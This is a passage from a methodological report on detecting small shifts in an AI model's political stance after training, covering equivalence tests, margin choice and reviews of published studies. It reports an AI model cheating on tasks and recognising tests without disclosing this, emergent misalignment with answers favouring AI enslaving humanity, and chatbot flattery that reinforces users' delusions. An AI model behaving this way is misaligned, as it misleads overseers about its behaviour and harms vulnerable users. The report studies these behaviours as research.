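The readings also varied between training runs. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds differed by about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while resampling the prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%. An error bar based on the prompts alone would therefore be much too narrow. Kaplan compared only three pairs of runs, however. Other internal measures may be steadier. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) trained Llama three times on each of two datasets, and its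 measure of social bias had a standard deviation of only 0.003 across seeds.

A worldview is a pattern in a model's replies, so activations alone can't establish that it has changed. They are more useful for showing where to look. If an activation reading changes much more than it does in the matched control or between seeds, but the replies stay the same, the company should try other settings and kinds of prompts before concluding there is no shift.

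### Narrow fine-tunes are easy positive controls

A positive control is a model known to have changed, used to test whether a method can detect a change at all. Researchers often use models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, but the changes in these models are unusually easy to detect.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, including some trained on bad medical advice from the same source as Kaplan's. They gave each model and its baseline random web text, averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens, and converted these differences into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to baking. Adding the differences to the model's activations as it wrote also made its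 text resemble the training data.

With these clues, an investigating agent based on GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject or aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many exchanges.

The traces were much weaker when the training was more varied. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agent generally failed.

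The company's transcripts cover many subjects, so a method that detects a model trained only on bad medical advice could still miss a three-point shift in the assistant. A fairer positive control would mix replies that favour looser immigration rules into the ordinary transcripts in small, known shares, say 1%, 5% and 20%, to find the lowest share the method detects.

The company could use the same approach on the visa transcripts it suspects, training models with none of them, half of them, all of them and twice as many, while keeping the total amount of training fixed. If those transcripts caused the whole shift and the effect is proportional, support for looser rules should be about 40%, 41.5%, 43% and 46%. Kaplan's results with reasoning on show that the effect need not be proportional, but if support is 43% in all four models, the visa transcripts are not the cause.

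## When can one conclude that nothing changed?

Suppose the company retrains its assistant without the visa transcripts and measures a shift of +0.5 points, with a standard error of 2. The shift isn't significant, but the company can't conclude that the assistant writes about immigration as it did before the training. The 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +4.4 points, so the three-point shift that started the investigation could still be there.

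*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a primer for psychologists, reports that one psychology journal had published 108 articles containing the words "no effect" by August 2016. Nearly all of them made the mistake of drawing that conclusion from a non-significant result.

In large studies, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a shift as important because it is statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, a shift of half a point would be significant, although it affects only one reply in 200. On *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, and *NOLLI* treats gaps below ten points as practically equivalent.

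### Two one-sided tests

No study can show that a shift is exactly zero, only that it is smaller than some margin. The company should set that margin at the smallest shift that would matter. In an equivalence test, the company starts by assuming that the shift is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and rejects that assumption only if the data contradict it.

The standard version comes from drug research, where a manufacturer may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. It consists of two one-sided tests, often shortened to TOST. If $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated shift and $m$ is the margin, the company needs both

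$$\frac{\hat\Delta+m}{\text{SE}}>1.645\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\hat\Delta-m}{\text{SE}}<-1.645.$$

The first inequality rules out a shift of $-m$ or lower, and the second rules out a shift of $+m$ or higher, each at the 5% level. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) proves that together they mean the interval $\hat\Delta\pm1.645\,\text{SE}$ lies entirely between $-m$ and $+m$. This is the 90% confidence interval, not the usual 95% one. Using two tests doesn't raise the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence above 5%, because the true shift can't lie beyond both ends of the range at once.

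The table shows the four possible outcomes for a margin of three points.

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1 | −1.5 to +2.5 | −1.1 to +2.1 | No shift detected, and any shift is within the margin |
| +1.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 to +2.5 | +0.7 to +2.3 | A real shift, but within the margin |
| +4 | 1 | +2.0 to +6.0 | +2.4 to +5.6 | A real shift, possibly beyond the margin |
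| +0.5 | 2 | −3.4 to +4.4 | −2.8 to +3.8 | Nothing settled |

With a standard error of 2, the company could not have passed the test whatever its estimate, because the 90% interval is 6.6 points wide and cannot fit within the 6-point range from −3 to +3.

Knopov and Shvai describe an earlier study by Knopov that had this problem. It compared two ways of training an image model, with two training runs of each. The methods scored within 0.006 of each other on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. That difference was inside the equivalence margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test failed (p = 0.33). With so few runs, the test had only about a 3% chance of passing. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs of each method, even if the two were identical. The company would have the same problem if it wanted to conclude that the visa transcripts make no difference in general, rather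 than just in one pair of models. If its models vary by 2 points from seed to seed, it would need about eight trained models and eight matched controls.

For a claim about one particular model, asking more questions is enough. To have 80% power when the true shift is zero, the standard error must be at most $m/2.93$, slightly less than the $m/2.80$ needed to detect a shift of size $m$. In the running example, the company therefore needs about 415 shared questions with ten replies each, instead of 380. If the true shift is one point, which the company would also consider harmless, it needs about 670 because that shift is closer to the edge of the margin.

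### Choosing the margin

The company has to decide how large a shift it can ignore, as it does when it sets the tolerance in a betting test. A statistician can calculate how many questions the test needs for a given margin, but can't calculate how large a shift customers should tolerate.

Effects on readers would be the most relevant basis for the margin, because they are the harm that worries the company. Suppose that reading a supportive reply instead of a neutral one raised people's support for looser rules by 2 points. If training turned 3% of replies from neutral to supportive, support among all readers would rise by 0.06 points, or 600 people in a million. Nobody seems to have derived a margin this way for a model's stance, and the 2 points would be hard to establish. A customer who wants help with a visa form may react differently from a paid participant in an experiment, and small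 effects could build up over many conversations. Someone would still have to decide whether 600 people in a million is few enough to accept.

Differences between existing models are much easier to measure. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of five points for comparing eight similar models because 30 to 48 points separated them from a better group. If customers already switch between assistants that are 20 points apart on immigration, a three-point change in one of them may seem minor. But the 20-point gap could itself be a problem, and this reasoning has the odd consequence that releasing a very slanted model widens the margin for every other model.

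A margin can also come from policy. Drug regulators often treat differences of up to 20% as clinically unimportant, and a company could write a limit into its release rules. A fixed limit makes results comparable across releases and commits the company to a standard before it knows the outcome. But the limit may be chosen only because it is a round number. Lakens doubts that psychology will get such general rules or should want them, and the choice of a limit for political slant would itself be open to political dispute. Small shifts can also add up across releases. Under a three-point limit, an assistant that moves almost three points in the same direction in each of five releases could pass every time and still shift by nearly 15 points, so the company should also compare each release with one fixed older model.

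When researchers have no theoretical or practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their sample gives them enough power to reject. This is honest, but it gives small studies wide margins. The company's first design, with a standard error of 2.2 points, would get a margin of about 6.4 points, so a rise from 40% to 46% would count as no change. Lakens answers that readers will see the wide margin and realise how little the study could rule out, but this works only if the company states the margin wherever it announces the result.

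Someone checking another group's finding can take the margin from the original study. Lakens gives the example of an experiment in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. A larger replication set its margin at 0.384 points on a seven-point scale, the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. The replication measured a difference of 0.03 points and passed the equivalence test (p = 0.004). This casts doubt on the original experiment, but it doesn't show that an effect of 0.3 points would be unimportant.

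### Margins chosen after the results

However the company chooses the margin, it should do so before seeing the data. Anyone who has seen an interval of −1.1 to +2.1 can pass the equivalence test by picking a margin of 2.5. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared a lighter method of fine-tuning with a fuller one. The average difference on one task was only 0.30 points, but the equivalence test failed with margins of one and two points and passed with a margin of three.

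*PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, used a seven-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the main results were in. All five comparisons passed. *PRISM* discloses the margin's origin and rightly calls the analysis exploratory, since nobody had shown independently that a seven-point difference was negligible.

If no margin was agreed in advance, the company can report the smallest one its data would support, which is $|\hat\Delta|+1.645\,\text{SE}$. For an estimate of +0.5, this is 2.1 points with a standard error of 1, and 3.8 points with a standard error of 2. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tested what models can report about their own computation, reported this margin because even trivial effects would have been significant with its 11,000 paired trials. Kaplan reports every null result this way. Readers can then apply their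 own standard, although they too should choose it before they see the reported margin.

### When the average passes and a topic does not

In the next example, the company divides its questions equally among four topics. Each topic's shift has a standard error of 2 points, so the average shift across the four has a standard error of 1 point.

| Topic | Estimated shift | 90% interval | Within three points? |
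|---|---|---|---|
| Work visas | +7 | +3.7 to +10.3 | No |
| Asylum | −1 | −4.3 to +2.3 | Undecided |
| Citizenship tests | −3 | −6.3 to +0.3 | Undecided |
| Border enforcement | −1 | −4.3 to +2.3 | Undecided |
| **Average** | **+0.5** | **−1.1 to +2.1** | **Yes** |

The average passes the equivalence test, although support for looser rules on work visas has clearly risen by more than the margin. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run, the share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points across seven traits, within the noise, but by about 18 points on self-interest alone. The interval for the overall score ran from −8.2 to +2.4, so an equivalence test with a five-point margin would at least have failed, whereas a company that looked only for a significant difference in that score would have found none.

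The company should therefore set a margin for each topic as well as for the average. It might allow five points on citizenship tests but only two on asylum, if it thinks a slanted reply about asylum could do more damage. How often customers raise a topic is a poor guide to the margin, because a rare question can matter a great deal to the person asking it.

To claim that *every* topic is within its margin, the company can test each one at the ordinary 5% level, without correcting for multiple tests. If some topic has shifted too far, the company would make this claim wrongly only if that topic's own test passed by chance. If the company instead tests all the topics and announces which ones are stable, it does need a correction. *PRISM* corrected for its five claims by using 98% intervals instead of 90% ones.

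Passing on every topic takes a lot of data. With 80% power on each of four independent topics, the chance that all four pass is 41%. With a three-point margin throughout and no true shifts, raising that chance to 80% takes about 620 questions per topic, or nearly 2,500 in total, compared with 415 for the average alone. If the company can't run that many questions, it should say which topics remain undecided.

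### What a passed test leaves open

Poor measurement usually makes a difference harder to find, which can make equivalence easier to claim. A judge that labelled replies at random would find no shift between any two models, and with enough replies its results would pass any margin. If the judge shrinks every shift to three quarters of its true size, as in the earlier example, true shifts of up to four points can pass a three-point margin on the judge's labels. The company should therefore correct the labels before testing for equivalence. It should also run the whole procedure on a positive control with a shift somewhat larger than the margin, and check that this model fails.

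Scores near the end of a scale cause the same trouble. Under the item response model, a change of attitude that raises support from 40% to 43% on one question would raise it from 97% to only 97.3% on another. Because of this ceiling effect, someone using mostly questions like the second would easily conclude that nothing changed. In Kaplan's study, a second judge rated replies from 1 to 7, and 97% of the matched control's replies got a 7. That judge found a difference of just 0.02 points between the control and the model trained on 75% harmful advice, the same model that shifted by 30 percentage points with reasoning off. Kaplan advises writing questions on which the model doesn't start near either end of the scale. The company can check this before training by testing the baseline model.

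The last comparison also shows that a passed test covers only the settings in which the company ran it. Likewise, even a large sample of prompts can't reveal a shift on a subject that its source leaves out. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that when a test suite's prompts are narrow or unrepresentative, new misbehaviour may go unnoticed until the model is in use.

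Finally, a model may answer differently when it suspects a test. Qwen mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 11% to 15% of Kaplan's questions, both before and after the medical training, but the most test-like questions showed no more drift than the others. However, models don't always mention their suspicions. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Evidence is mixed on whether such suspicions affect behaviour. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling agents they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them what the evaluation measured changed their success rates substantially. In a tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice,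 2026), adding one line about a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on a task from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

None of these experiments concerned political stance, but a model can easily guess what a bare question about immigration rules is testing. Two models could answer it equally carefully and still write differently for customers. Prompts taken from real conversations are the best available protection against this. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that context resembling real use seems to make models much less likely to recognise a test.

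## What have measurements before and after training found?

In the best-known comparisons of models before and after training, the reported shifts are ten points or more. Researchers have tended to study training that was likely to change a model a lot, and few of their experiments could have detected a three-point shift.

### Which stage of training moves a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues followed four small models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. They took their test questions from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. They had GPT-4o rephrase the prompts as questions, grouped them by meaning, and chose 11 topics on which values clearly differ, such as immigration and the death penalty. After filtering out purely factual questions, they drew 50 at random from each topic to form a 550-question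 test set called V-PRISM.

Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then gave the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. Two researchers checked 100 replies and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%, though they could apparently see its labels, which tends to raise agreement. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 replies. Both are overall figures, so they don't show whether GPT-4o was equally accurate on replies from before and after the models were trained.

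Supervised fine-tuning shifted stances considerably. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a log of conversations with a public chatbot, raised its share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, raised neutral replies by 1 point and supportive ones by 15. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views, but each dataset leans toward one stance. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

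Both versions started from the same model, so fine-tuning itself can't explain why they ended up so different. But the datasets aren't matched controls, because they also differ in style and WildChat is more than five times as large. The rise in neutral replies is also ambiguous, because GPT-4o was instructed to count avoiding the question as neutral. WildChat's replies came from an older OpenAI model that often declined to take sides, and in a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussion. The model fine-tuned on WildChat may therefore have learned to avoid immigration more than to discuss it evenly.

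The shift on WildChat came within the first 9% of training. Bhatia and colleagues call this figure the drift time, the fraction of training that passes before a stance's share enters the 95% confidence interval around its highest or lowest value. A noisier measurement has a wider interval, which the share enters sooner, so drift times mean little when the shift is small.

For preference training, the researchers used two popular datasets and three methods: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its earlier version. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no" drift, but their results for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, suggest more. The table shows the change in supportive replies, in points.

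| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change action | +20 | +1 | +27 |

These changes are much smaller than 38 points, but most are larger than the change the company is worried about. The +2 for DPO on immigration is also misleading, because neutral replies fell by 12 points while opposing replies rose by 10.

Bhatia and colleagues suggest that preference training usually does little to change a model's stance because the chosen and rejected replies in standard datasets differ more in style than in stance. To test this, they built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposed reply. On immigration, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support by 53 points when the supportive replies were the chosen ones, and its opposition by 46 points when the opposed replies were. PPO moved support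 by at most two points in either case.

That model had first trained on WildChat. In the results for the version trained on Alpaca, PPO with opposed replies cut support on immigration by 35 points. The appendix gives the same changes in two different tables, so one is probably a copying error. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that PPO always preserves a model's stances.

The smallest shift V-PRISM could detect with 50 questions is about 11 points, by a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. In the running example, the variance of the difference on one question is 0.077 with five replies from each model, so the standard error over 50 questions is √(0.077/50), or 3.9 points. The changes of 38 and 15 points are well above the 11-point minimum, but the +5 and +7 on abortion are below it. The true minimum may be lower, because a reply that GPT-4o rates as 60% likely to be supportive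 counts as 0.6 instead of 1, which can reduce the noise. The reduction will be small if GPT-4o's probabilities are nearly always close to 0 or 1.

By the same calculation, all 550 questions together could detect an average shift of about 3.3 points. But an average of support for abortion, immigration and the death penalty doesn't correspond to any political position.

### From a mixture of opinions to a model's answers

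Bhatia and colleagues mostly used existing datasets, whose slant they could only estimate. Liu and colleagues controlled the slant directly. They took 460 American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained models on 11 mixtures of these answers, using half the questions, each reworded 25 ways, and kept the other half to test whether the effect spread to new questions. Their template check also showed that reversing the answer options can reverse a result.

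Three base models went through five training paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning. One path stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely.

The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group, leaving out answers that match neither:

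$$\text{Agr}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. The amplification score is how much further the agreement score lies from 50% than the training mixture does. If 70% of the training answers were Democratic and the agreement score is 85%, amplification is 15 points. The next table averages the published scores over the three models and three pairs of groups.

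| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| Then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| Then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| Then DPO and GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| Then GRPO and DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions the training covered, the models usually became more one-sided than their data. On the other questions, even where the score was negative, the answers moved towards the group with more of the training data, but by less than the mixture did, and they moved little further once one group's share passed about 70%.

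Some of the amplification comes from the scoring. Liu and colleagues recorded only each model's most probable option, without using a judge. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, matching training data that are 60% Democratic. Scoring only the top option would count every answer as Democratic, for 100% agreement. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank, most of all for supervised fine-tuning, but it didn't disappear. When they trained and tested the models with reasoning, agreement stayed close to the proportions in the training data.

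The study compares models trained on different data mixtures. It has no usable measurement from before training, because the base models hadn't learned the answer format and picked the first option on at least 95% of questions. For the company's question about causes, comparing mixtures is more useful than a baseline would be. Adding five general-knowledge examples for every opinion example, which diluted the opinion data to one sixth of the total, didn't remove the amplification. The company's visa transcripts are probably a much smaller share of its data than that, and they don't state opinions on survey questions.

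Undoing a slant was sometimes harder than creating one. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture restored equal agreement from every starting point. With DPO followed by GRPO, no mixture restored it for 4 of the 11 Llama starting points, 5 of the Qwen ones and 8 of the OLMo ones.

Training results vary by chance, so comparing a single pair of models gives limited evidence. Across three seeds, the agreement score on party questions had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and path. By a rough calculation, two single runs would have to differ by about 5 to 30 points for a reliable comparison. The steady trend across all eleven mixtures is much stronger evidence than a difference between any two runs.

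The result closest to the company's problem is that distillation, in which a small student model trains on a larger teacher's answers, can pass on the teacher's slant through unrelated data. Liu and colleagues paired teachers with opposite leanings, whose agreement scores differed by an average of 63 points on the covered questions. They trained students only on the teachers' answers to questions about common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. The paired students' opinions then differed by an average of 1.5 to 5.6 points on the covered questions, depending on the student model, and by 1.0 to 3.8 points on the others.

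The company suspects a shift of a few points from data that never mention the subject, but the evidence for such a shift is weaker than the evidence for the amplification. Some of the test sets have only 52 questions, so one changed answer can move the score by about two points. Each average covers 45 pairs of students, which makes it more precise, but many of the pairs share questions or teachers, and the published averages have no uncertainty intervals. The best evidence is that the difference had the expected sign for every student model, training path, task and pair of groups when the researchers averaged over the other factors. A learned preference for certain option numbers can't easily explain this, since the difference also appeared when the teachers had answered with letters or in free text.

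### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic case of training that affects unrelated subjects. In the original experiment, which Kaplan summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AI should enslave humanity. Training on the same code had little effect when the code was presented as being for educational use. This was effectively a matched control, and it suggests that the context of the code, rather than the code itself, caused the misalignment.

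The experiment's eight main questions were enough to show this because an ordinary assistant almost never says that AI should enslave humanity, so even a few such answers are a clear change. The same questions would be nearly useless for detecting a small shift in stance. If the true shift varied between questions as much as in the running example, the standard error would be 3.5 points even with unlimited replies. After allowing for the small number of questions, the minimum detectable shift in one model would be about 12 points.

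Misaligned answers are often rare even after training. Kaplan cites work by Dickson on nine open models, in which training on insecure code raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.07% to 0.68%. Detecting such a rise in a single model would take about 1,600 independent replies from before training and another 1,600 from after. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format.

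Whether training has side effects also depends on its topic. Training on insecure code mostly didn't make Qwen 2.5 models misaligned, but Nghiem and colleagues, also cited by Kaplan, found that training on bad medical advice did make one of them misaligned. A company that finds no side effects after training on one set of transcripts therefore can't assume that the next set will have none.

Researchers disagree about what the narrow training does. Giordani, whose view Kaplan adopts, argues that it erodes the model's earlier safety training more than it teaches new behaviour. If stances work the same way, a model whose stance shifts might be returning to how it wrote before its developers made it more balanced, even if the transcripts have no slant. The company could check for this by comparing the trained model with a version from before the safety training, if it has one.

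Another way to look for broad changes is to ask a model about itself. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares how models rate their own morality on six moral foundations. After misaligned training on trivia, the average scores for five of them, including care and loyalty, rose by 0.34 to 0.50, while the score for authority fell by 0.08. The increases are large relative to the standard deviation of the scores before training, which was typically 0.2 to 0.4. Kaplan warns against detecting drift this way, because the parameters that may have changed also produce the self-description.

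None of these experiments measured political stance. In Graham and colleagues' study of economics answers, a slant spread to other topics, such as criminal justice. That study is a closer guide to what the company might find.

### Successive releases of the same model

Most users encounter a changed model when its developer releases a new version. The new version can differ in size, original training data and further training, so comparing the two versions shows what changed for users but not which of these differences caused it.

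Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, compared three generations of each of four open model lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, in three templates. Software extracted the chosen option from each answer, so again there was no judge. From one generation to the next, benchmark scores changed by an average of 8.0 points, counting rises and falls alike. Random error alone would produce some change on this measure, because rises and falls don't cancel out. In simulations with no true change, the average was 2.2 points.

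The simulations treat the templates as independent and ignore that every model got the same questions, so Fan and colleagues present the ratio of 3.6 as a description and not as a significance test. If the simulated noise is about right, a single change on one benchmark has to be about 8 points to be detected reliably. The changes also varied widely around the average. Qwen scored 42.5%, 51.3% and 24.7% on truthfulness in successive generations, while Mistral stayed between 50.0% and 51.2%. Nearly half of all the changes were decreases. A result from an older version is therefore a poor substitute for testing the new one, although these benchmarks don't measure political views.

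A model can also change while keeping the same name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply for eight behaviours, four harmful (such as flattery and reinforcing delusions) and four helpful (such as pushing back).

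In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-4o also showed nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat interface. When the researchers tested the same API model name two months apart, the behaviour reversed. They can't see what the provider changed, so this might reflect a new model, new hidden instructions or something else.

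The two people's grades agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.52 for the overall measures of harmful and helpful behaviour, but the main results were the same with either person's grades or GPT-5's. Kirgis and colleagues give 95% intervals based on the variation between conversations. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, which is roughly enough to detect a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. Pairing conversations that share an opening helps less than usual, because the simulated user reacts to what ChatGPT writes and the conversations soon diverge.

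Naser (2026) is closer to the subject of worldview because it traces changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, neither Naser nor Kirgis and colleagues state how small a change they could have detected.

Repeating old prompts shows how much change to expect when the model stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 97.5% to 98.8% of Claude's answers matched when researchers repeated identical prompts two to four weeks later. Only 85.6% of a GPT model's answers matched after a few days. The paper also reports drift under an unchanged model name elsewhere in its data, from a cause the researchers couldn't identify, and recommends repeating some earlier prompts before combining data from different dates. With a match rate of 85.6%, comparing single answers would show many changes unrelated to training, even if the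 average were stable.

### The companies' own tests of political bias

OpenAI reported a 30% fall in political bias for its GPT-5 models, measured on 500 questions. This could be a large shift or a tiny one, depending on the starting score. A 30% fall is 3 points if the score started at 10, but only 0.3 points if it started at 1.

A relative change is even harder to confirm in ordinary use. OpenAI estimates that at most 0.01% of replies in real traffic show political bias. Detecting a 30% fall from that rate would take about 1.5 million replies from each model, so testing with deliberately political questions is more practical.

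Anthropic's evaluation compares Claude with other companies' models. Running the same prompts and grader on successive versions of Claude would measure a shift. Anthropic's graders and GPT-5 disagreed about Llama 4, which is a reason to check the grader separately on each version.

### How small a shift each study could detect

In the table, ≈ marks rough calculations that don't appear in the studies. The calculations for Bhatia and Betley use the variances from the running example, and the others use each study's noise or sample size.

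| Study | Prompts | Scoring | Controls | Smallest shift resolved | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and colleagues | 550 questions, five replies each | GPT-4o, checked by people and by Gemini | Different datasets on the same model; reversed preference labels | ≈ 11 points per topic | Fine-tuning moved neutral replies on immigration by up to 38 points; standard preference training usually did less |
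| Liu and colleagues | 52 to 100 questions per test set | Most probable option, no judge | 11 opinion mixtures; three seeds for party | ≈ 5 to 30 points between two single runs | Models exaggerated the slant of their data on covered questions |
| Betley and colleagues | Eight main questions | Aligned or misaligned | Same code with an educational purpose | ≈ 12 points in stance | Insecure code led to misaligned answers on other subjects |
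| Kaplan | 30 questions per trait, six wordings each | AI classifier and a second judge | Null tests, matched control, known doses | About 3 to 11 points | Reasoning hid most of the shift in one model |
| Fan and colleagues | 200 questions from each of five benchmarks | Extracted option, no judge | Simulation with no true change | ≈ 8 points per benchmark | Scores moved by 8.0 points on average between generations |
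| Kirgis and colleagues | 14 conversations per model and interface | Two people and GPT-5 | Chat interface against API | ≈ 1.1 standard deviations | Behaviour reversed within two months under one model name |
| OpenAI | 500 questions on 100 topics | Political bias score | Earlier models | Depends on the starting score | GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower |
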